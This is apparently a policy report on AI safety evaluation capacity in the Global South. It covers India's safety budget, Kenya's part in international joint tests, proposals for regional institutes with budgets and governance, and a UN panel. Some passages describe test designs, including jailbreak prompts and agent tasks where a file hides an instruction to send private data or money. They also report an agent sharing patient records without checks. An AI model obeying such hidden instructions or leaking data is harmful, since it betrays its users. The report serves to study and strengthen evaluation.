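India's AI safety budget is a little over $2 million for five years. Britain's initial £100 million for the task force that became AISI was more than 50 times as large. SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site, mistakenly gives the entire mission's budget as the safety programme's, which overstates it by a factor of about 500.

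A general lack of skills probably isn't the explanation. The ministry told the committee that India has the world's second-largest pool of highly skilled AI and data specialists, and the 400 proposals for what became five projects suggest that many researchers wanted to do safety work. Few of them can have experience with frontier evaluations, because people learn that work mostly by doing it, which requires access to the models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India's immediate priority should be the ability to test AI systems independently, ahead of writing more principles.

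Access was an obstacle to testing Mythos that a richer institute could not have removed, because Washington decided who got the model. Even Britain lost its early access for a time. But limited access does not explain why India had no fully constituted institute. Such an institute could have tested Fable 5 as an ordinary customer from July, within the limits of the model's safeguards. It could also have run open-weight Chinese models such as Qwen on Indian computers, as some Indian companies were already considering.

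That leaves political priority, for which the evidence is strongest. Within about three months after Mythos was announced, CERT-In had a working war room and the finance minister was speaking publicly about the negotiations. The IT ministry has also set up a high-level group of ministries to coordinate AI policy. According to Business Standard, the government has maintained that it sees no reason to slow India's AI efforts and wants to focus on applications and models that meet people's needs. Anthropic's plans in India fit this preference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported in December that the company's new laboratory would also work on scientific research, and that government portals could be among its first projects.

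The choice is defensible for a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere, because repairing a flaw in a banking system protects people immediately, while an evaluation may only confirm what AISI has already published. But India could do both. Tripling the safety budget would cost another ₹40.92 crore, less than half of what the mission reserved for overheads and contingencies, and the extra money could pay for a small team of testers to work alongside CERT-In.

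## Kenya's role in the international joint tests

Kenya, unlike India, is a member of the International Network, the main body through which governments test AI models together. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The reports on the last two exercises list who designed each test, who ran the models and who checked the answers, so they show how much of the work Kenya did.

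### Kenya's institute

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the Network's launch in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya was the only African country there. President William Ruto had created the envoy's post in March 2024, and Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* places the office within both the presidency and the foreign affairs department. Countries could join without a dedicated institute because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) also covers "government mandated offices".

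The reports on the joint tests credit a "Kenya AISI", but it is unclear what kind of body this is. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises the national AI strategy of March 2025, under which Kenya would "potentially develop a national AI risk and safety institute". Kenyan staff had already worked on the second joint exercise by then, so the team probably existed before the government settled its legal form.

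Adan and colleagues say the institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record of dedicated computing power. The team is small. Adan and colleagues count the same four Kenyan authors on each of the last two reports, compared with twelve from Singapore.

### The first exercise: three institutes and one model

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The first consisted of school mathematics problems. The second tested reading comprehension and included unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would make up an answer. The third compared its performance in 14 languages. The institutes wanted to compare their methods more than to learn about Llama.

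*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three institutes got different scores for the same model on the same mathematics problems. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. An institute that had not run the model could have contributed little to that correction, because it would have had no logs of its own to compare.

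On the reading test, the American team put extra work into its instructions to the model and scored 82.7. With basic instructions, Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3.

The United States ran the language test and found that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The worked examples were all in English, which may have disadvantaged the other languages. The report names only the three lead institutes. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing the results for the two African languages.

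### The second exercise: Kenya checks the Kiswahili answers

Kenya's own work first appears in the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) summarised in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the exercise's language tests, which Singapore led with Japan as co-leader. Britain led a separate set of tests on cybersecurity.

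The language tests covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore then ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing platform, and a third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language checked the answers and the third model's decisions, using an annotation guide that Singapore had written. Kenya did this for Kiswahili and wrote the section on the results.

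On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. They did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these.

The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili. The report does not identify which model was which, so a Kenyan bank could not use the finding to choose between Mistral and Gemma.

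The Kenyan annotators noticed problems that someone who did not know Kiswahili would probably have missed. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Others described part of an illegal procedure before explaining that it was illegal. In one case the model promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The judge also made mistakes, such as classifying an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as "no refusal".

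Even so, Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers. Japanese had the highest rate, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. The Japanese team reported that annotators could see the judge's verdict while forming their own, so these figures may be too low. For the third exercise, the Network kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

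### The third exercise: Kenya writes fraud tasks

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates its publication to 17 July 2025, during a meeting of the Network in Vancouver. The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on cybersecurity.

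In the first strand, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger, and the agent passed if it did not carry it out. A third kind was ambiguous. For example, an agent might have to send information to one of several people with the same name, and the safe response was to ask which one. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

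Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and impersonation, and the simulated tools needed to run them. These made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks. Apart from the two leaders, only Kenya's and France's institutes contributed new tasks. Kenya also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, annotated the results and wrote the section on them. In less than six months, it had gained some say over the content of the test, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules.

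The agents did badly in every language. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed 23%. In Kiswahili they passed 51% and 20%, so the language was not unusually risky overall. However, Model B failed all 29 of the openly malicious Kiswahili tasks about sensitive information and all 13 of the fraud tasks with a hidden instruction. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks, but when a user asked it to share patient records for "research purposes", it did so without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

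All these figures come from a single run. With 156 tasks, chance could move a pass rate of 50% by about eight points in either direction. Kenya's ten tasks are far too few to interpret on their own, since one different outcome would change the score by ten points. If Kenya wanted to know how readily a model helps with phishing in Kiswahili, it would need to write more tasks and run each one many times. To do that, it would have to run the model itself or persuade someone else to do so.

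In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They varied the settings to see which ones affected the success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records of these runs.

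### Automated judges that fail in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu

In the fraud and leakage strand, two AI judges and human annotators labelled the same results. The AI judges' pass-or-fail labels differed from the humans' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The AI judges were usually too lenient, and in one task they treated moving money out of stolen accounts as a harmless request.

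Kenya's section reports that the two judges disagreed with the humans on 37.7% and 41.6% of the Kiswahili tasks, slightly above the maximums in the main text. Both rates are very poor. The humans passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili results, so a judge that marked everything as a failure would have disagreed with them no more often than these two did.

The published pass rates are based on the human labels, so the automated judges' errors did not distort them. But human annotation is slow, so an institute with only a few days to test a new model before release would have to rely on automated judges for much of the work, even though they are unreliable in these languages.

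Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of countries with the least control over those tools. Kenya did not set the scoring, and no Indian institution belonged to the Network when it tested Hindi and Telugu. They do not claim that this lack of control caused the failures. A simpler explanation is that AI models learn from much less text in these languages than in English. Even if that is the cause, the people best able to notice the tools' errors were not in charge of the tools.

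Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025. In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the Network had changed its name and that Britain would coordinate it. Since then the Network has published guidance on how to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists follow-up articles by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. Members also use the Network's discussions to promote their own aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Kenya's documented access to models through the Network ended with the third exercise.

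### Four questions about who controls an evaluation

Opoku, who founded an index of African AI governance, regards Kenya as a model for the continent and a co-author of global AI rules. The record supports this view as far as diplomacy goes. In July 2026, for example, Thigo's office helped convene a meeting on AI evaluation alongside a United Nations conference in Geneva. *Governing AI* (2026), an account by IDinsight, one of the co-hosts, warns that a government can store its data at home and still depend on models it cannot inspect.

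Adan and colleagues are less impressed by membership alone. Their study examines evaluations under four headings:

- **Power** covers design authority and infrastructure authority, the two kinds of control that they distinguish.
- **Access** means the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, including how long they last, whether it can renew them, and whether it runs models or only sees someone else's results.
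- **Adequacy** means whether the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the model.
- **Independence** means whether the evaluator can choose, repeat, publish and continue its tests without anyone's approval.

Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports. This credit is recorded separately and does not raise Kenya's rating for independence, because a co-author may still be unable to run the test.

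### Twelve African projects

The researchers looked for evaluations involving African languages, institutions or users between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. The projects fell into three groups, which the researchers call configurations.

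In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, which the study calls "extractive collaboration". Two are Kenya's contributions to the joint exercises. The study rates Kenya's independence as none in the second exercise and minimal in the third. Another is a Barcelona-led study of an AI model that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but the Spanish team did the design and analysis. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so hardware costs did not keep the hospitals out. The fourth, led by the American university Georgia Tech, tested medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries and had no authors from African institutions.

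Five projects had African-led designs but no infrastructure of their own, which the study calls "dependent innovation". For Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several co-authors. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support, and AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, relied on credits from two companies. The other two projects, a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, ran no models.

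The last three projects had African-led designs and at least partial control of their infrastructure. The study calls this "constrained independence". Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to buy about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for a speech recognition study. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, using their own computers and some paid cloud services. Both rate high for independence. Lelapa AI, a South African company, rates only partial because its computing power came from free credits that Microsoft could withdraw.

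Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. With only 12 cases, they describe it as a documented pattern rather than a statistical result. The ratings also depend on their rule that a grant belongs to the evaluator but free credits only partly do. If they had treated Sunbird's grant like Lelapa's credits, SAfriSenti might have been the only project with a high rating.

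The two successes show that an African team with modest resources can run a sound evaluation under conditions it sets, but not that it could do the same with a frontier model such as the next version of Mythos. Sunbird tested speech models it had trained, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing language models. Neither needed a foreign company's permission to look inside an unreleased product, and none of the 12 projects documents that kind of access.

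### Ten institutes, and the comparison with Canada

Kenya's limited role might reflect a lack of money. To find out, Adan and colleagues also coded what the reports record about each of the ten member institutes in the three exercises. Of the exercises in which each institute had a recorded role, the table shows how many it ran models in, helped to design, or led. "Helped to design" means that the institute led the exercise or contributed new parts to it.

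| Institute | Ran models | Helped to design | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | none |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | none |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| Kenya | none | 1 of 2 | none |
| Canada | none | none | none |

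In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. The EU's AI Office, in the opposite position to Kenya, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. The study treats this "execution without design" as a fourth configuration and did not find it among the African projects.

Canada is the most useful comparison. It is a rich country, yet there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Its staff translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the sections on those languages and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. They also had to work with prompts that did not suit their country. One was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there. The Canadian team urged the Network to consider regional and cultural context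 when designing future tests.

Money alone therefore does not explain who ran the models. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, and Kenya may have too. The public reports do not show how the members divided the work, and Adan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a role was chosen or imposed. They plan to interview participants to find out. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, so the lack of a record does not prove that Kenya never ran a model. The institutes are also not a fully independent check on the African findings, because both sets of data include Kenya's part in two of the exercises.

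There is still some evidence that Kenya's position was unusual. The institutes of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya were the four that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and only Kenya's had no record of running models. France and South Korea had not run any in the second exercise either, but five months later both ran their own variations, France on a model it hosted itself and South Korea on models of different sizes. A member could evidently start by annotating and move on to running tests, at least if it had the computers and staff.

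Kenya's main obstacle to repeating the second exercise was probably finding enough computing power and people to operate it, rather than getting permission. Vij and colleagues state that Singapore put the data and measures for that exercise on Moonshot, which is open-source software, and anyone could download the two models. The study is correct that the records show no right for Kenya to repeat the test, but Kenya did not need one. Continued access to the closed model in the third exercise, however, would depend on the developer.

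### Conditions for a fairer joint test

Adan and colleagues conclude by proposing conditions that anyone could check against the published record of a joint test. They apply these conditions to Kenya's part in the third exercise.

| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads the work on at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including its measures and scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring |
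| Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met: Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform |
| Participants have written terms of access that last several years | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and testers check the automated judges in each language | Partly met: the tasks covered regional risks, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are co-authors, with no documented right to rerun the test or reuse its materials |

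The Network could meet the last condition at almost no cost, and it largely did so for the second exercise by publishing the data. Checking the judges is also affordable, because the Kenyan team has already produced human labels that a developer could use to test a better judge. Direct access to computing power is more expensive, and the study argues that it should come with funding for a permanent institution. All 12 African projects depended on temporary grants, credits or testing periods, and a team that loses its computers between projects cannot test the next model.

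Letting every member lead part of a test could make the results harder to compare, since the three institutes in the first exercise got different scores even on school mathematics. But they found Singapore's error of more than six points only because all three had run the same test. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in the same way, but there is no record of anyone repeating the Kiswahili tests.

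## Proposals for regional evaluation institutes in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America

Kenya has a small testing team, and most African governments have none. A survey of 41 African countries found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and proposes a single institute for the continent. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, who co-wrote the paper, later led the study which found that African evaluators who had only design authority never had more than partial independence. An institute shared by many states is one way to pay for the infrastructure those evaluators lacked.

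### The African proposal

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks of AI in the region and develop policies for managing them. It would also set up local teams for particular problems, such as AI-generated disinformation, and represent African priorities abroad. Segun and colleagues separately recommend test sets in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum. The forum would run for at least ten years and negotiate with foreign technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

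The plan for testing frontier models is much less developed. The paper says the institute "should work to secure access to advanced compute" for this purpose. Computing power is an obstacle, since Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. But more of it would only let the institute run open-weight models. To test a closed model before release, the institute would also need the developer's permission. The closest the paper comes to proposing a way to get this permission is the forum's joint negotiations. The paper also doesn't specify a host country, budget or number of staff.

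*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) supports a similar institute but is more specific about its political affiliation. The institute would operate through the African Union and build on the Union's existing AI strategy and data policy. Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa, argues that Africa's 54 countries cannot each build a sophisticated testing body and should pool the few experts they have.

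An earlier proposal came from the youth organisation Encode before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues asked richer governments to begin a feasibility study of institutes in the Global South within six months, with plans for implementation within two years. The African proposals still leave open the questions such a study would have to answer.

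### Southeast Asia's network and the Global South's

Southeast Asian governments have gone further, at least formally. On 26 October 2025, the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration establishing an AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* describes a permanent secretariat and expected partnerships with outside organisations on training and research.

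The ASEAN AI Safety Network has taken longer to set up than its supporters expected. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026 (*Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In July 2026 he was still promising it "within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The declaration had left ministers to define the operating framework and funding model, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

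The network may not test anything even once it opens. CADE lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and supporting the development of safeguards. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) treats the network as a supporting mechanism for a working group on AI governance. But Singapore's institute is already an experienced tester, having helped to lead all three of the International Network's joint exercises. ASEAN could ask Singapore to run tests for the whole region, though the other members would then depend on Singapore much as Kenya did.

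The third initiative, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, is a group of research and civil society organisations that launched in February 2026 at India's AI summit, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works. They announced five projects for the first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for public procurement, evaluation methods, and tests of health information systems.

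These organisations can start work without waiting for ministers to agree, but they have no government authority to request an unreleased model. The five projects mostly concern how AI performs in use. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete. Without coordination, the same few specialists could have to attend all of the meetings.

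### Latin America's audits

Latin America's experience is mostly in auditing AI systems that governments and hospitals already use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews this work for Eticas, an organisation that has carried out much of it. Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in the region's public sector, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade.

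Brazil has the best-documented case. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it with Eticas. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors compared the system's predictions with what happened to the patients. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its high-risk predictions were correct for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women. The system also missed deteriorating women in that age group unusually often. The auditors recommended that the developer recalibrate the system and that hospitals warn their staff.

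Other Latin American audits began in universities and courts. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires found contaminated training data in a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. In Buenos Aires, the law restricted a police facial recognition system to searches for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations showed that police had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. In Chile, the university group GobLab has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models.

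A regional institute could draw on these people, but their work has not given them access to unreleased frontier models. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. This is still a larger share than the 0.2% that India's AI mission set aside for safety.

### What an institute could do with $10 million a year

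Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new AI safety institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff. They give no breakdown, and the budgets must vary widely, since Britain began with £100 million for the task force that became AISI. The staffing figure is plausible because the EU's AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The budget below shows how a regional institute might spend $10 million a year. The prices are assumptions, chosen to show which items matter most.

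| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at an average full cost of $100,000 | $4.0 million |
| Queries to closed models | 10 models, each using 20 billion tokens at $10 per million | $2.0 million |
| Rented computers for open-weight models | 40 advanced chips running all year at $3 an hour each | $1.1 million |
| Secure premises | Guarded test rooms, a separate network and constant monitoring | $1.5 million |
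| Translation and annotation | Freelance speakers of 25 languages | $0.5 million |
| Training, travel and reserve | | $0.9 million |

The allowance for queries is based on AISI's test of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, would use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at the assumed price. Twenty exercises of that size would cost $200,000 per model. An institute could therefore afford serious tests of several models a year but would have to choose which ones.

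Testing in many languages would be harder to organise than to pay for. The International Network's last joint exercise had 156 tasks in each language. With 25 languages and two models, annotators would have to check 7,800 results. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,950 hours, or about a year's work for one person. But the work would have to be split among speakers of all 25 languages, and the institute would need them on call to finish before a model's release.

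The salary figure is probably the weakest assumption. An average of $100,000 might be generous for administrators in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur, but it would not keep an engineer whom a frontier developer wanted to hire. AISI had a much larger budget when it recruited from the leading laboratories. A regional institute could train younger researchers instead, though some would leave once they had experience.

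The cost of secure premises is also hard to estimate, because national institutes can rely on other parts of their governments. AISI, for example, had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A regional institute would begin without such a partner unless its host provided one. The institute could postpone the most dangerous tests and start with tests on fraud, data leaks and languages, which need less protection.

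Five years at this level would cost $50 million, plus the cost of building the secure site. The $50 million is less than a thousandth of the $60 billion continental AI fund that African governments announced in 2025. The institute would need a funding commitment that renews automatically, unlike the temporary support that earlier African projects relied on.

### Dividing the cost among 20 states

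If 20 states split an annual budget of $10 million equally, each pays $500,000. A state spending that amount alone could hire five people at the assumed salary, but would have nothing left for computers or a secure site. The pooled budget could cover staff, computers and a secure site. However, an equal split would burden a small, poor country far more than the largest economy in the group.

A scale based on national income would change the shares considerably. Suppose one member has 40% of the group's combined income, four have 10% each, and the other 15 split the remaining 20% equally. The final column of the table applies the United Nations' 22% cap on any member's share, with the other members making up the difference in proportion to their incomes.

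| Member | Equal shares | Shares by income | Shares by income, 22% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest economy | $500,000 | $4.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Each of four middle-sized economies | $500,000 | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Each of 15 small economies | $500,000 | $133,000 | $173,000 |

If contributions are set by income, a small state pays about a quarter of what it would pay under equal shares. But if the largest member withholds its money, the institute loses $4 million, as much as it spends on all its staff, whereas under equal shares it would lose only 5% of its budget. The limit reduces this risk but does not remove it, and it costs each small state about $40,000 more. That seems worth the money, especially if the institute also keeps a reserve large enough to replace the largest contribution for a year.

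### Hosts, vetoes and donors

The host country would have more influence than its vote suggests, because it would issue visas to the staff, supply the electricity and police the building. It might also be the state best placed to spy on the work. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 report that accused China of eavesdropping on the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa through surveillance cameras. China denied the accusation. A developer would ask about that episode before sending an unreleased model to a laboratory at the same address.

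Kenya has experience in the joint tests, and South African universities have run evaluations on their own computers, so either country could make a case for hosting the institute. It might help to put the political secretariat in one country and the test site in another. Whatever the location, the founding agreement would need to protect the institute's premises, staff and records from the host country's authorities, though it could not protect the institute from a measure like the American export ban of June 2026.

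A veto over publication could do more damage to a regional institute than a difficult host. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. A ministry and the international institution that had funded the system received the completed report in March 2020, but neither published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years later without naming the country. The development bank did publish the Robot Laura audit, which was less alarming.

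Governments that own an evaluation institute would repeatedly be tempted to block its reports. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, and if its network applied that rule to test reports, any member could block one. A member might do so to protect a local company, or a foreign developer that had promised it a data centre. A safer rule would let the institute's director publish after a fixed period, during which members could correct errors and add a written dissent. Staff could still withhold dangerous details such as attack instructions.

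Members will also disagree about what a result means. Like the nuclear test-ban organisation, a regional institute could publish its data and leave the final judgement to governments. Members could choose the annual test programme by majority vote, and any small group, perhaps three members, could require an additional test. A minority worried about a particular model could then have it tested without persuading states that had already bought it.

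Foreign funding gives donors a less visible kind of veto. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development projects is $350–600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. Regional institutes in Africa, Asia and Latin America would probably seek money from the same dozen. If one donor supplied $6 million of an institute's $10 million budget and then left, the remaining $4 million would cover salaries but not tests, and if two institutes relied on that donor, both could fail in the same year.

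The members themselves may depend on one foreign government. If 12 of the 20 states rely on the same leading AI power for loans or cloud computing, they could vote to avoid testing its models even if that power gives the institute nothing. This is a real possibility in Southeast Asia, where the Hanoi declaration encourages ASEAN's dialogue partners, including the United States and China, to help with financing. In July 2026 Kao said in Shanghai that ASEAN and China had a strong basis for closer coordination on safety norms.

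Capping any outside donor's share of funding at 10% or 15% would reduce the first danger, and giving a small group the right to demand a test would reduce the second. Developers should probably give no money. Relying on their free credits would also be risky, because a company could punish an unwelcome report by ending them. The credits would still be tempting, because an institute with the budget above would otherwise pay $2 million a year to the companies it tests.

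### Whether to test frontier models or welfare systems

Galdon Clavell and Magaard object to the whole model behind these institutes. AI safety institutes concentrate on what frontier models might do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But governments already use AI to allocate welfare, assess children and guide people to health care or farm credit, and almost nobody checks whether it works. Rich countries have other forms of scrutiny, including 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain. In most of the Global South, they argue, an institute devoted to frontier models would be the only scrutiny, and it would not examine the systems that affect people now.

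The unpublished child-welfare audit is their best evidence. The system's designers wanted to find children at risk of harm, but they trained it to predict which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, because the model could predict that outcome best. As a result, the system was least likely to find children whom the authorities had never noticed. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included nobody of that age.

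The system's reported accuracy was just as misleading. Its score of 0.94 measured how well it ranked children across all possible thresholds. Only about 3 in 1,000 children experienced the predicted outcome, separation. The threshold in use flags the top 5% of children, and it caught 73% of those who would be separated. For every 1,000 children, the system therefore flags 50 to find about two of the three who would be separated. The auditors found this without testing a frontier model, and such a test would not have revealed it.

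Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate how narrow the existing institutes are. The International Network's joint exercises also covered privacy, fraud and data leaks. But those exercises used simulated tasks, which cannot show how a real system affected the people it scored. Eticas has an interest in more audits because it performs them, but that does not weaken the evidence from the audits.

One institute could do both kinds of work, as Segun and colleagues and Orembo envisage. Orembo distinguishes a model's own abilities from the harms that arise when an institution uses it, and wants African institutions to test imported frontier systems in local conditions. The two overlap more each year as public services adopt general-purpose models. Eticas assessed a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India, and found that its developers had no structured defence against hidden instructions that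 could manipulate it. The joint exercise of July 2025 tested agents for the same weakness. A team able to run that test on a frontier model could also run it on the chatbot.

Auditing a welfare system would still differ from testing a frontier model. Testers have days or weeks with an unreleased model, while a welfare audit may need months of records on what happened to claimants. The audit may also embarrass a government that pays for the institute, whereas a frontier test may annoy a foreign company. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access, much as a developer might deny access to a foreign tester. Some members would prefer the institute to study American chatbots, but members would have to give it a right to inspect their own systems.

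An institute that tests both frontier models and systems already in use might neglect the systems already in use. Frontier testing brings invitations to international meetings, and a new model every few weeks can always seem more urgent than last year's benefit decisions. Members could prevent this by reserving part of the budget, perhaps half, for systems already in use. Starting with those systems is also practical because members can provide access themselves, and the institute can build a record before it asks a developer for an unreleased model. Until it gets one, members will know more about their own welfare systems but will still have to rely on what others tell them about the next model like Mythos.

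## United Nations bodies as a shared source of technical assessment

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, whereas a regional institute would serve only its own members. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

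The UN also has an expert body that assesses AI for all member states, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Eight of the panel's 40 experts come from African countries, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the International Network. But the panel works from existing research and has no power to test models.

### The panel's members and mandate

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. The secretary-general holds an open call and proposes 40 members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

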